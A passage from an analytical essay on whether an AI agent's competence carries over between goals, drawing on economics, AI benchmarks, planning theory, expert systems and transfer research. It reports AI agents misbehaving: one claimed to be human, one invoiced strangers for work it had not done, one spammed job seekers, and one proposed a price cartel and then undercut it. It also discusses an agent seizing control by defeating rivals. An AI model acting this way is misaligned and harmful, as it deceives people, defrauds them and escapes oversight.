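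Economic growth can't increase the supply of some other goods. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), called them *positional goods*. Suppose several families bid for the only house that overlooks a bay. The richest can pay $2 million and the second richest $1.5 million, so the richest family gets the house for slightly more than $1.5 million. If every family's wealth doubles, the price rises to slightly more than $3 million and the same family wins. An agent can get such a good by becoming richer than its rivals, but if they all become equally good at making money, none of them is closer to its goal.

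An agent that buys something may not be able to undo the purchase. The economist Oliver Williamson used the term *asset specificity* for the degree to which an asset loses productive value when its owner puts it to a different use. An asset can be specific because of its location, its design, the skills its workers have learned or the customer it serves. A delivery van is useful to almost any business, but a press that only bends wire into paperclips may be worth little more than its scrap metal.

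Suppose a paperclip company spends $6 million on vans and a warehouse and $4 million on presses. If it then wants to switch to malaria research, it might recover 80% of what it spent on the vans and warehouse but only 5% of what it spent on the presses, for a total of $5 million. The other half of its wealth was specific to paperclips. Renting general-purpose machines would have made switching easier, but each paperclip would probably have cost more. To pursue one goal efficiently, an agent often has to exchange money, which it could use for any goal, for assets that are harder to convert to other uses.

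Specific assets also weaken an agent's position with its partners. If a company builds a power station next to a coal mine, the mine's owner can demand a higher price for coal, because moving the power station would cost the company even more. Williamson argued that firms use long contracts, or buy their suppliers, partly to avoid this.

### AI agents in business

Researchers have measured how well AI agents earn money, but not how well they could then use it for other ends. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the testing company Andon Labs, describes a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. Each task is simple, but the models often did worse the longer they ran. The paper notes that the ability to acquire capital and manage resources could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones.

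Andon Labs' newer test, *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2, and the run ends early if it can't pay for more than ten days in a row. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the vending machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, some go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The table gives some results from the leaderboard in September 2026.

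| Rank | Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 22 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 19 |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | 15 |

Astra has a clear lead, but the gap between second and third place is far smaller than the margins of error. The scores of successive leading models rise by about $822 a month, according to a straight line fitted by Andon Labs. The best models kept using their tools at a steady rate throughout the year, so they seem to have overcome the decline that *Vending-Bench* found. They also got good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers.

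Weaker models failed at this. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought soda for $2.40 a can and energy drinks for $6.

Astra multiplied its starting money by 31 in one year, but its profit was only about $41 a day. A single machine has a limited number of customers, and once an agent can keep it stocked, more capital hardly helps. If Astra had started with $50,000, its daily profit would probably have been much the same. *AutoVend* (2026) therefore examines how agents perform at different scales and at individual sites. It also warns that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent did well or badly.

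Real businesses have been harder for AI agents. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes an agent called Claudius that ran a vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic. At first it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Futurism reports that a later agent, with $1,000 and a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal*, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

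Andon Labs then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The company had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report by the news site SFGate that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. The founders say they opened it to learn what agents can't yet do, so the losses don't mean the experiment failed.

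Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a harsher trial, in which the company gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done, and the company immediately voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Almost every agent chose to wait for most of the time, and Muse paused for more than 40 hours straight.

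Three days is very little time to start a business, and the account comes from the company that ran the trial. Even so, the agents had $2,100 between them and spent only about $360 on real-world transactions, so they evidently lacked good ideas for using the money more than they lacked money. Like Sen's neighbors, two agents with the same $300 can differ greatly in what they are able to do with it.

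### What computing power can and cannot speed up

The seven agents also used about $2,800 of computation, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else. With ten times as much computation, they could have sent many more invoices and emails, but they might not have gained a single customer.

Computing power is easy to switch from one task to another. The same graphics chips can train a language model, simulate protein folding or render a film. An agent that changes its goal can usually keep its chips and change only the software.

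Hardware still limits the ends that computing power can serve. Bitcoin-mining chips compute one hash function and are useless for almost anything else. GPUs are much more flexible, but their designers have to decide how much space to give to different kinds of arithmetic. Language models can use low-precision numbers with only a few bits each, whereas some scientific simulations need 64 bits to keep small errors from building up. According to Nvidia's specifications, its eight-chip HGX B300 system, from 2025, does about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with about 296 trillion for its predecessor, the HGX B200. The newer system is faster at the low-precision arithmetic that language models use. An agent that bought it to run a chatbot and later took up climate simulation might have been better off with the older one.

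The connections between chips also limit what computing power can be used for. Ten thousand home computers can search for a password together, because each can test its own guesses. They would train one large network very slowly, because they would have to exchange results constantly over ordinary internet connections.

Computation also stops helping when something else is the bottleneck. Suppose a project needs *E* years of experiments and *C* years of computation, one after the other. With *k* times the computing power, it takes

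*T* = *E* + *C*/*k*

years. This is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. The table compares two projects that would each take ten years at first. A drug project consists of six years of trials and four of computation, while the search for a mathematical proof requires 9.9 years of computation and about five weeks of checking by people.

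| Computing power | Drug project | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10 times as much | 6.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 times as much | 6.0 years | 0.1 years |

With a thousand times the computing power, the proof takes about six weeks, but the drug still takes six years. A better simulation could reduce *E* by showing in advance which drugs will fail, which would save whole trials. That would help a great deal, but someone would first have to run experiments to show that the simulation is accurate.

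A shortage of data can limit an agent just as slow experiments can. According to the scaling law for transfer discussed earlier, no amount of pretraining can fully replace examples of the target task. If those examples come from patients with a rare disease, an agent can't get more of them by buying chips. Materials can also be a limit, since a faster computer can find a better design for a bridge but can't supply the steel to build it.

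Even when a goal requires only computation, a large increase in computing power can bring little progress. If the goal is to find a file whose hash begins with as many zero bits as possible, each additional zero doubles the work, so an agent with a million times the computing power can find only about 20 more zeros in the same time.

### Does influence carry over from one matter to another?

Andon Labs also runs an Arena, in which several agents sell from competing vending machines and can email one another. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a 2026 run in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. The agent could start an agreement by email, but breaking it would presumably have made the next one harder to arrange. Influence depends on what others are willing to do, so an agent can't store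 or use it as freely as money.

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how far influence carries over from one issue to another. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), David Baldwin started from the familiar puzzle that strong countries often fail to get their way with weak ones. For example, the United States had recently lost a war in Vietnam, and the Arab oil embargo of 1973 had affected its foreign policy.

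When strong countries fail to get their way, one explanation is that they lack the skill or determination to use their power well. Baldwin preferred the explanation that observers had assumed power to be useful for purposes it didn't suit. He compared this to holding an excellent bridge hand in a game of poker. Planes carrying nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack, but they may be no use for rescuing a captured ship at short notice.

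If countries fail mainly because they use their resources badly, an advanced agent that plans better would convert influence into results more efficiently, whatever its goal. But if they fail because they have the wrong kind of resources, better planning could at most help the agent recognise this sooner.

Baldwin argued that political power has no equivalent of money. Countries have no common measure for comparing missiles with trade influence, and no market where they can exchange one for the other. A country that can deter a nuclear attack can't trade that ability for the leadership of the developing world. He accepted that some resources are more versatile than others, and put money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises near the top. But he held that whether resources are sufficient depends on the goal, just as one can't say whether an architect has enough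 materials without knowing whether he is planning a birdhouse or a cathedral.

The political scientist Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, defended the opposite view, that military force is useful well beyond the battlefield. He claimed that power becomes more fungible the more of it a country has. Baldwin and Art debated the question again in *Security Studies*, Baldwin in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999) and Art in *Force and fungibility reconsidered* (1999).

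Linkage is one way military force could influence other matters. A country that protects an ally can hint that its protection depends on a trade concession. This can work only if the ally needs protection and believes the country might really withdraw it. How far military power can be converted into other gains therefore depends on the ally as well as on the size of the army.

Baldwin replied to the claim about size that a country with more resources can do more things, but that this doesn't make any particular resource more fungible. A rich woman can buy more than a poor one, yet her dollars are no easier to exchange than anybody else's. He seems right about what "fungible" means. But Art's point still matters for an agent whose goal might change, because a large stock of power usually contains many kinds of resources. A great power has trading partners, spies and banks as well as missiles,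 so it is more likely to have something that suits a new purpose.

The record since then gives Baldwin some support. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2025) argues that the United States has repeatedly failed to turn its overwhelming military superiority into political success, including when it tried to replace hostile governments with friendly democracies after September 11, 2001. Defense Priorities is a think tank that favors military restraint, so it has a reason to stress the failures. Successful deterrence is also hard to count, because the attacks it prevents never happen. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that Baldwin's position is less absolute than critics might suppose, and that he considers military force fungible to a degree that varies with the situation.

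### When more resources are useless or harmful

The conversion model assumes that extra resources never reduce what an agent achieves, but for some goals they don't help either. Someone who wants to know how a coin will land on Friday has to wait until Friday, however rich she is. An agent that wants a wild island to stay as it is has nothing to spend money on if the island isn't under threat.

For other goals, more resources do harm. Suppose an agent wants to keep a secret, and each of its helpers has a 1% chance of letting it out. With ten helpers, the secret has about a 90% chance of staying safe, and with a hundred, only about 37%. The agent might be better off with no helpers, even if they would work for free.

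Some goals are about the resources themselves. An agent whose goal is to minimise the world's electricity use has a reason to switch off its own computers, and a monk who has taken a vow of poverty would break it by keeping an inheritance. But the monk can give the money away. A resource that an agent can discard without loss can't leave it worse off, which is why additional options are at worst useless in the theorems about power-seeking.

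This reasoning fails when other people respond to what an agent has before the agent can discard it. Baldwin points out that a candidate for mayor who threatened the voters with nuclear weapons would be certain to lose, and that merely possessing such weapons hurts a country that wants one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. Missiles that are good for striking first can weaken deterrence, because a rival that fears a sudden attack has a reason to attack sooner. Scrapping the missiles in secret would leave the rival just as afraid.

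## When is an agent built for one goal more efficient than a general one?

An agent may face a choice between flexibility and efficiency when it learns, like a company that gives up flexibility for cheaper paperclips by buying a press that bends them. In the argument for goal-independent competence, an agent can replace its objective and keep its world model and planner. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that fully separating these parts is possible but takes a lot of resources, and that we shouldn't treat it as the normal case.

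A general agent has to learn and store information that is irrelevant to its present goal, because a later goal might need it. It also has to work out its plans when it needs them, because it can't prepare plans for a goal it doesn't have yet. An agent that will only have one goal can ignore the irrelevant information and prepare its plans in advance. Millidge thinks the important question is how much efficiency an agent loses by being general. A few general systems could do nearly everything if the loss is small, but a large number of specialised systems would outperform them if it is large.

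### Planning on the spot or in advance

*Direct optimisation* means searching for a good action at each decision, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of continuations before a move. *Amortised optimisation* means doing the computation for planning once, in training, by learning a policy or value function that is quick to use afterwards.

Suppose a developer has a program that scores a chatbot's answers. She can have the chatbot write 16 answers to every question and show the user the one with the highest score. Or she can use the scores to train the chatbot, so that its first answer is usually good. Training takes a lot of computation, but answering each question then takes about a sixteenth as much as it does with the first method. If users start to prefer shorter answers, though, she has to train the chatbot again, whereas with the first method she only has to change the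 scoring program.

Let *T* be the cost of training, *D* the cost of planning one decision directly, and *a* the cost of one decision with the trained policy. Training pays off if the agent keeps its goal for more than

*N* = *T* / (*D* − *a*)

decisions. If *T* is a million units, *D* is 1,000 and *a* is 1, that is about 1,000 decisions. An agent that keeps one goal for a million decisions would pay two million units with training and a billion without it. But if its goal changes every 100 decisions, training a new policy each time costs ten times as much as planning directly.

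A small grid shows what goes wrong when an agent keeps an old value function. Suppose a robot lives in a building with nine rooms. It gets 100 points for reaching the north-east room, and the prize shrinks by 10% with every step it takes. After training, its value function is:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 81 | 90 | 100 |
| Centre | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| South | 66 | 73 | 81 |

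The robot can now act without searching, by always moving to the neighboring room with the highest value. Then somebody moves the prize to the south-west room. From the middle of the building, the robot should go south or west, but those rooms have a value of 73, while the rooms to the north and east have 90. It therefore heads for the north-east room, the farthest from the prize, and does worse than a robot that wandered at random.

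The robot's transition model is still correct, because going east from the middle room leads to the same place as before. The robot can therefore use it to compute new values. It gives the south-west room 100 points, then goes through the other eight rooms and gives each one 90% of the value of its best neighbor. It needs four passes through these rooms, because the farthest one is four steps away. Each pass predicts the result of four possible moves in each of the eight rooms, so the four passes take 128 predictions.

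This is easy for nine rooms but impossible for a world with 2^100 states, where the robot would have to search only a small part of the world at every step. It also couldn't follow one long plan, because small prediction errors grow over time. Planners therefore usually start again after each step or two, which adds to the computation that direct optimisation needs.

Some methods compromise between the two. The forward-backward agents described earlier plan for many goals at once in training, and their shortfall of about 15% roughly indicates how much performance is lost to generality in those small worlds.

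### A model that predicts only what matters

A specialised agent can also save on its world model. Suppose a robot looks after a cellar with a pump and a lot of boxes. The pump is either working or broken, and the boxes can be in any of 500 arrangements, so the cellar has 1,000 states. Each day, the robot either services the pump or tidies the boxes. If its goal is to keep the pump working, it needs to know only four numbers:

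| Pump today | Robot's action | Chance that the pump works tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Service | 99% |
| Working | Tidy | 90% |
| Broken | Service | 80% |
| Broken | Tidy | 0% |

A complete model would need a probability for every pair of states under each of the two actions, which is two million numbers. As long as the boxes don't affect the pump, the two-state model leads to exactly the same decisions. But it wouldn't help a robot find the Christmas decorations, because it leaves out the boxes.

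Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a general definition of when a simpler model is good enough. Many planning methods repeatedly update the value of a state *s* by the rule

new value of *s* = average of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × *v*(*s*′)]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, *v* is the current value function and *γ* again discounts later rewards. The average depends on the policy and on the model's predictions. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they always give the same result when the planner applies this rule to them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions can't tell the models apart, so it may as well use the simpler one.

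As the set grows, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. Grimm and colleagues proved a bound on how fast this happens. A complete model of the cellar has 1,998,000 numbers that can vary independently. Any value function that depends only on the pump is a combination of two functions, one for each state of the pump. A model that gets those two right can leave up to 1,996,000 of the numbers free, or 99.9%. Each further independent function lowers this limit by 2,000, and once there are 1,000 in total, only the true model is left. This fits the earlier result that an agent with *n* states needs about *n* times as much exploration to prepare for every reward function as for one.

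If an agent has room for only a small model, training it to predict everything can be a mistake. In the cellar, most of the variety is in the boxes, so a small model might learn a lot about them and little about the pump. Grimm and colleagues proved that the model with the most accurate predictions overall can be wrong about a goal even when another model of the same size would be exactly right. They compared the two kinds of training on simple tasks, such as walking through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, and the advantage was greatest when the models had to be very small.

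The best-known program of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. It learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. The model it plans with predicts rewards, values and promising moves, but doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues suggest that value equivalence explains much of MuZero's success. MuZero is evidence that specialised models can work well, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the results don't show how many goals one model can serve.

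*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that the usual ways of learning a model don't take into account what the model is for, so the model may include irrelevant features of the environment. But an irrelevant feature can become relevant later. If a pile of boxes starts to block the pump's outlet, the robot with the two-state model will see the pump fail more often and have no way to find out why. A general model takes more resources to learn, but it protects an agent against some surprises even when the agent has only one goal.

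### Training a forecaster for one decision

In business, people often predict a quantity and then choose the best action given the prediction. A more accurate prediction doesn't always lead to a better choice. Suppose a driver can choose between the coast road, which will take 30 minutes today, and the hill road, which will take 40. The table compares two forecasts.

| Forecast | Coast road | Hill road | Total squared error | Road she takes | Time lost |
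|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 38 | 85 | Hill | 10 minutes |
| B | 10 | 60 | 800 | Coast | None |

Forecast A is much more accurate, but it puts the roads in the wrong order. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training forecasters on the time lost instead of the squared error. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) writes this loss as

loss = *c* · *w*\*(*ĉ*) − *z*\*(*c*)

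where *c* is the list of true costs, *ĉ* is the forecast, *w*\*(*ĉ*) is the decision that looks best given the forecast, and *z*\*(*c*) is the lowest cost that any decision could have achieved.

Training a forecaster directly on this loss is difficult. If forecast A put the coast road at 38.5 minutes instead of 39, the driver would still lose ten minutes, so the loss would stay the same even though the forecast had improved. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore used a substitute loss that changes more gradually. In tests on finding short routes and choosing investments, their method could lead to much better decisions, especially when the forecasting model was based on false assumptions.

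A goal can also affect what data is worth collecting. Mo Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, warns against gathering data simply wherever predictions are most uncertain. The driver, for example, doesn't need to know whether a third road takes two hours or three if another road is faster either way.

### When the goal-neutral method wins

Training a forecaster for one decision isn't always better. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) proved in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that this depends on whether the forecaster's assumptions can describe the truth.

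Suppose a baker decides every evening how many loaves to bake the next day. A missed sale costs her nine times as much as an unsold loaf, so she should bake enough to meet demand on 90% of days. She assumes that demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 loaves, but she doesn't know the average. If she is right about the curve, she should bake 12.8 loaves more than the average.

She could predict first by estimating average demand from her records and adding 12.8. Or she could train her model for the decision by choosing the figure for the average that would have minimized her past costs. In this simple case, that means baking the number of loaves that would have been enough on 90% of past days.

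If her assumption is correct, she should predict first. Both methods approach the right number of loaves as she collects more records, but the second depends mostly on the busiest days, while the first makes good use of every day. With plenty of records, the average squared error in the number of loaves is 2.9 times as large with the second method, so she would need 2.9 times as many records to do equally well with it.

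Now suppose that average demand is 100 but the true standard deviation is 20. She should then bake about 126 loaves. With many records, the two methods give these results:

| Method | Average demand she infers | Loaves she bakes |
|---|---|---|
| Predict first | 100 | 113 |
| Train for the decision | 113 | 126 |

The first method gives her a true belief but leads her to a bad decision. The second leads her to the right decision but leaves her with a false belief about average demand, which will mislead her if she later needs to know that average, perhaps to decide whether to rent a bigger shop.

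Elmachtoub and colleagues found the same pattern for a broad class of decisions. They measured regret, which is how much worse a decision is than the best possible one. Predicting first makes regret above any given size less likely when the assumptions are correct and there is enough data, but it does worse when the assumptions are wrong.

Although no model is exactly right, predicting first can still have the advantage over goal-specific training when data is limited and the assumptions are nearly right, as *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) showed. If the baker assumes a standard deviation of 10 and the true value is 11, predicting first gives her a smaller average squared error until she has about 140 days of records. After that, the error from her false assumption matters more than the noise in her data.

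Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, studied the intermediate range, where the error from false assumptions is about as large as the error from noise. They found that neither method is always better in this range. Some false assumptions also do almost no harm. The baker could be quite wrong about her quietest days and still bake the right number of loaves, as long as she is right about the average and how far busy days exceed it.

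These results suggest that a more capable agent could gain more from specialising if it collects more data but keeps the same flawed model, and less if it also improves the model, since predicting first then becomes more attractive. The baker, for example, could estimate the standard deviation along with the average, and her assumptions would be correct again. An agent with the computing power to use rich models therefore has less to gain from goal-specific forecasts than one whose model has to fit on a small chip.

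### How far down does a goal have to reach?

Christiano's doubts about equal efficiency had more to do with how an agent might have to be organized. In the discussion on Arbital, he suggested that at some level of detail, an agent's behavior must reflect its goal. But strong orthogonality seems to require that an agent can contain very large computations almost unrelated to its goal.

In Christiano's example, an agent uses only 0.0000001% of its storage for its goal. If the goal were spread evenly through the agent, a part would need about 125 megabytes of storage to hold one bit of it. Smaller parts would have to work without information about what the agent wants. If they need that information, the agent must use more storage and communication for its goal, and a complicated goal will need more than a simple one. An agent could refer to a complicated goal indirectly, for instance by pursuing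 whatever goal is written in a certain letter, but even the reference might take up more space than the simplest goals. Christiano therefore thought that pursuing human values was more likely to put an agent at a disadvantage than pursuing paperclips.

Much ordinary work can be done without knowing the final goal. Hospitals and casinos use the same payroll software, for example. Van Dijk and colleagues' simulated agents did well with half the usual goal information, but they needed the other half for the last tenth of their performance. This supports Christiano's suspicion that an agent can't perform perfectly if too much of its behavior is generic.

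Christiano also suggested that some useful learning methods may naturally pursue goals about an agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, and that redirecting them towards the outside world might always take a fixed share of the agent's resources. A share of 10% would keep even the largest agent below the 95% yardstick, whereas a fixed amount would hardly matter to a large agent.

Christiano's other worry was that an agent may contain processes that are good mainly at spreading within it, as cancer cells spread in a body. An agent with a definite goal would have to keep suppressing them, while one that only wanted to expand could let its character drift. He offered all of this as speculation, and he thought the best reason for doubt was how little anyone knows about how such agents would work.

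### Which goals survive competition?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition would be unlikely to produce a brilliant paperclip maximiser, although one could exist. Such an agent would have to keep its concept of a paperclip usable as its understanding of physics changed, go on wanting paperclips after learning that its goal was an accident of training, and resist changes that would make it more adaptable. According to the post, rivals that value intelligence for its own sake avoid this burden, so they should win in the long run, though it doesn't claim that they would be kind to humans.

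An obvious reply is that a prediction about who wins a contest doesn't contradict strong orthogonality, because the thesis concerns which designs are possible, not which ones people build or which ones survive. A flightless bird may be excellent at finding food on its island, even if it would soon die out on a mainland full of foxes.

This reply doesn't answer the whole argument, because some of the burdens would make the agent itself less efficient. People making paperclips for the aliens' money would also have to keep track of what counts as a paperclip, so that burden doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage. But any special difficulty in protecting the goal would count against strong orthogonality. The post doesn't estimate this difficulty. Its main evidence is that human drives for status and exploration have led to rockets and abstract mathematics. This shows that goals can change as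 minds become more capable, but nobody designed humans to keep their original goals, so it is little evidence of how hard keeping them would be.

If a general agent is less efficient, how much that matters depends on the kind of competition. In Christiano's model of a single race, a 5% handicap hardly matters. But if two populations of agents start at the same size and one produces 5% fewer copies in every generation, it makes up only 0.6% of the total after 100 generations.

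An agent could escape this pressure by defeating its rivals early and preventing new ones from appearing. The post treats this as the central difficulty for its argument, and responds that such an agent would still need great intelligence to keep control. That is plausible, but an agent without rivals could keep control even if it were slightly inefficient. One commenter doubted that intelligence would win even in open competition, because ants thrive by being well adapted to their surroundings, and huge numbers of simple, fast-copying agents might do the same. The reply was that humans don't compete with ants for control of the world, and could change the environment faster than ants can adapt.

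### A general agent can build a specialist

A general agent can use specialized methods for some tasks. People are bad at multiplying large numbers in their heads, so they built calculators. Likewise, an agent with a general world model can train a small network for a task that comes up often, and go back to planning directly when the task changes.

Suppose a general AI system can read handwritten postcodes for one cent each. It could also spend $5,000 on training a small network that reads a thousand of them for one cent. The table shows what the work would cost.

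| Letters | General system only | Including the cost of a specialist | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $5,001 | General system |
| 10 million | $100,000 | $5,100 | Specialist |

Compared with a rival that already has a trained network, the general system spends $5,000 more on the larger job and $999 more on the smaller one. The difference is never more than the cost of building the specialist, and it is less when the job is too small to justify building one. If the rival paid to train its network itself, it has no overall advantage on the larger job.

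The general system may even train the specialised network more efficiently, because it can reuse what it already knows, as Hernandez and colleagues' pretrained networks did when they learned Python. Millidge's trade-off is therefore less severe for an agent that can create specialised tools than for one that has to commit permanently to a single design.

Specialising can still put a general agent at a large disadvantage. Practice may be slow or dangerous, as when a robot learns to handle fragile objects by breaking some. There may also be no time to practise. An agent with ten minutes to land a damaged plane can't spend a week training a better pilot, while a system built for such emergencies could act at once. In a race to occupy a market, a rival whose specialist was ready a year earlier may have taken all the customers by the time the general agent catches up.

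Some skills are also hard to hand over to a separate tool. Reading postcodes is easy to hand over because the task has a clear input and right answer. A negotiator has to judge every new offer against the goal, so the agent would have to tell a specialist negotiator almost everything about what it wants, then check that the specialist was pursuing it. If Christiano is right that goals must influence most levels of behavior, many tasks are more like negotiating than reading postcodes, and a general agent would have to retrain much of itself to match a specialist.

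## Which goals depend mainly on specialist knowledge?

An agent that takes up a new goal may have to learn a great deal before it can plan well or train a specialist. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987; longer version 1991), the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that a system performs a complex task well primarily because of its specific knowledge about that task, including facts, methods and rules of thumb. They called this the *Knowledge Principle*. They also held that only a small part of such knowledge can be generalised to other fields without losing most of its power. If so, an agent that changes its goal can reuse much less than the argument for goal-independent competence assumes.

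Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others began building at Stanford in 1965. It worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. The table shows how many structures it still had to consider for one 20-carbon compound as it used more kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
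| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

The NMR rules eliminated all but one of more than a million structures, but they would not help someone run a shop. The result in the last row is only partly due to expertise, because NMR also provides a new measurement of the molecule.

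### A few rules or a million facts

Other figures in the paper suggest that specific knowledge can be powerful while being only a small part of what an agent needs to know. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that, for many useful tasks, a program needs only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to become competent, and about as many again to get most of the way to full expertise. They put common knowledge, such as that water flows downhill, at about a million items. If we count items, the shared term S is about 1,000,000 and the goal-specific term s(*g*) is between 100 and 2,000. The lowest total is then 99.8% of the highest, well above the 95% yardstick.

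The Knowledge Principle is therefore compatible with nearly equal efficiency if every item of knowledge takes about the same effort to learn. But the number of rules matters less than how hard they are to get, since an agent might read one rule in a second and need ten years to discover another.

### What became of the systems

Programs like Dendral became known as *expert systems*, and companies built thousands of them. They were competent only within their own fields. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a skin disease program that might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They argued that people avoid such mistakes by falling back on general knowledge or on analogies with other fields.

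Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were thriving. Gill found that most of the abandoned systems hadn't failed technically and that the main causes were managerial, such as developers leaving or users not accepting the system, so their disuse is weak evidence against the Knowledge Principle.

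Lenat's remedy for narrowness was Cyc, a project he started in 1984 to write down common sense by hand. The 1987 paper predicted that this would take about a decade, $50 million and 200 person-years of work. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) reports that the project eventually used about $200 million and 2,000 person-years and collected some 30 million assertions, but never achieved the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting. Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged possible insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

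Language models have since learned much of this common knowledge from text, without anyone typing it in rule by rule. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected machines to learn quickly by reading only after people had entered a large stock of knowledge by hand, and they dismissed the hope for a big enough neural network as wishful thinking. They were wrong about the method, but the success of language models doesn't show that a competent agent can do without much knowledge, because the models learn from vast amounts of text.

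### What chess masters remember

Human experts provide another test of how specific competence is. Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters remember positions far better than weaker players, though they don't consider more moves. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated his memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a board with 24 to 26 pieces, set up as in the middle of a real game, and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. On the first attempt, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four.

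Chase and Simon then placed the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. Chase and Simon proposed that a master sees a real position as a few familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*. A person who can hold about five chunks in mind, each containing four or five pieces, can remember 20 or more pieces. Random boards contain few familiar groups, so the master has to remember individual pieces like anyone else.

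The experiment was small, with only one player at each level. Later studies found that strong players remember random positions slightly better than weak ones. Even so, most of the master's advantage depends on patterns that occur only in chess. The experiment doesn't show how quickly a master could learn the patterns of another game, which is what matters if an agent changes its goal.

### Does training in one field help in another?

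Psychologists call it *near transfer* when training helps with a similar task, and *far transfer* when it helps with a very different one. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of many experiments in which children learned chess or music or practised memory tasks, then took tests of other skills. The benefits looked promising until Sala and Gobet separated the experiments by what the untrained children did. In some experiments these children had no special activity, while in others they also did something new, which allows for the effects of excitement and high expectations. The table gives the average benefit in standard deviations. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points.

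| Training | Compared with no special activity | Compared with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

On an IQ scale, the benefit of music falls from nearly four points to less than half a point. Memory training helped with other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations compared with another activity. There was little evidence on chess, since only one study compared it with another activity, which found a benefit of 0.10 standard deviations.

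Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, looked at 14 such reviews, which covered 21,968 people and also included video games. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they used only studies that compared training with another activity and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect of music training is still disputed. Bigand and Tillmann (2021) reanalysed the data from an earlier Sala and Gobet review, argued that it had mixed up near and far transfer, and found a significant benefit of 0.23.

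### Why people who are good at one test are good at others

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even though skills transfer poorly. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, and a single factor typically accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation in a varied set of tests. Sala and Gobet report that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on general cognitive ability, and that stronger players score higher than weaker ones. They conclude that this is because able people are more likely to take up chess and excel at it, not because chess makes people smarter.

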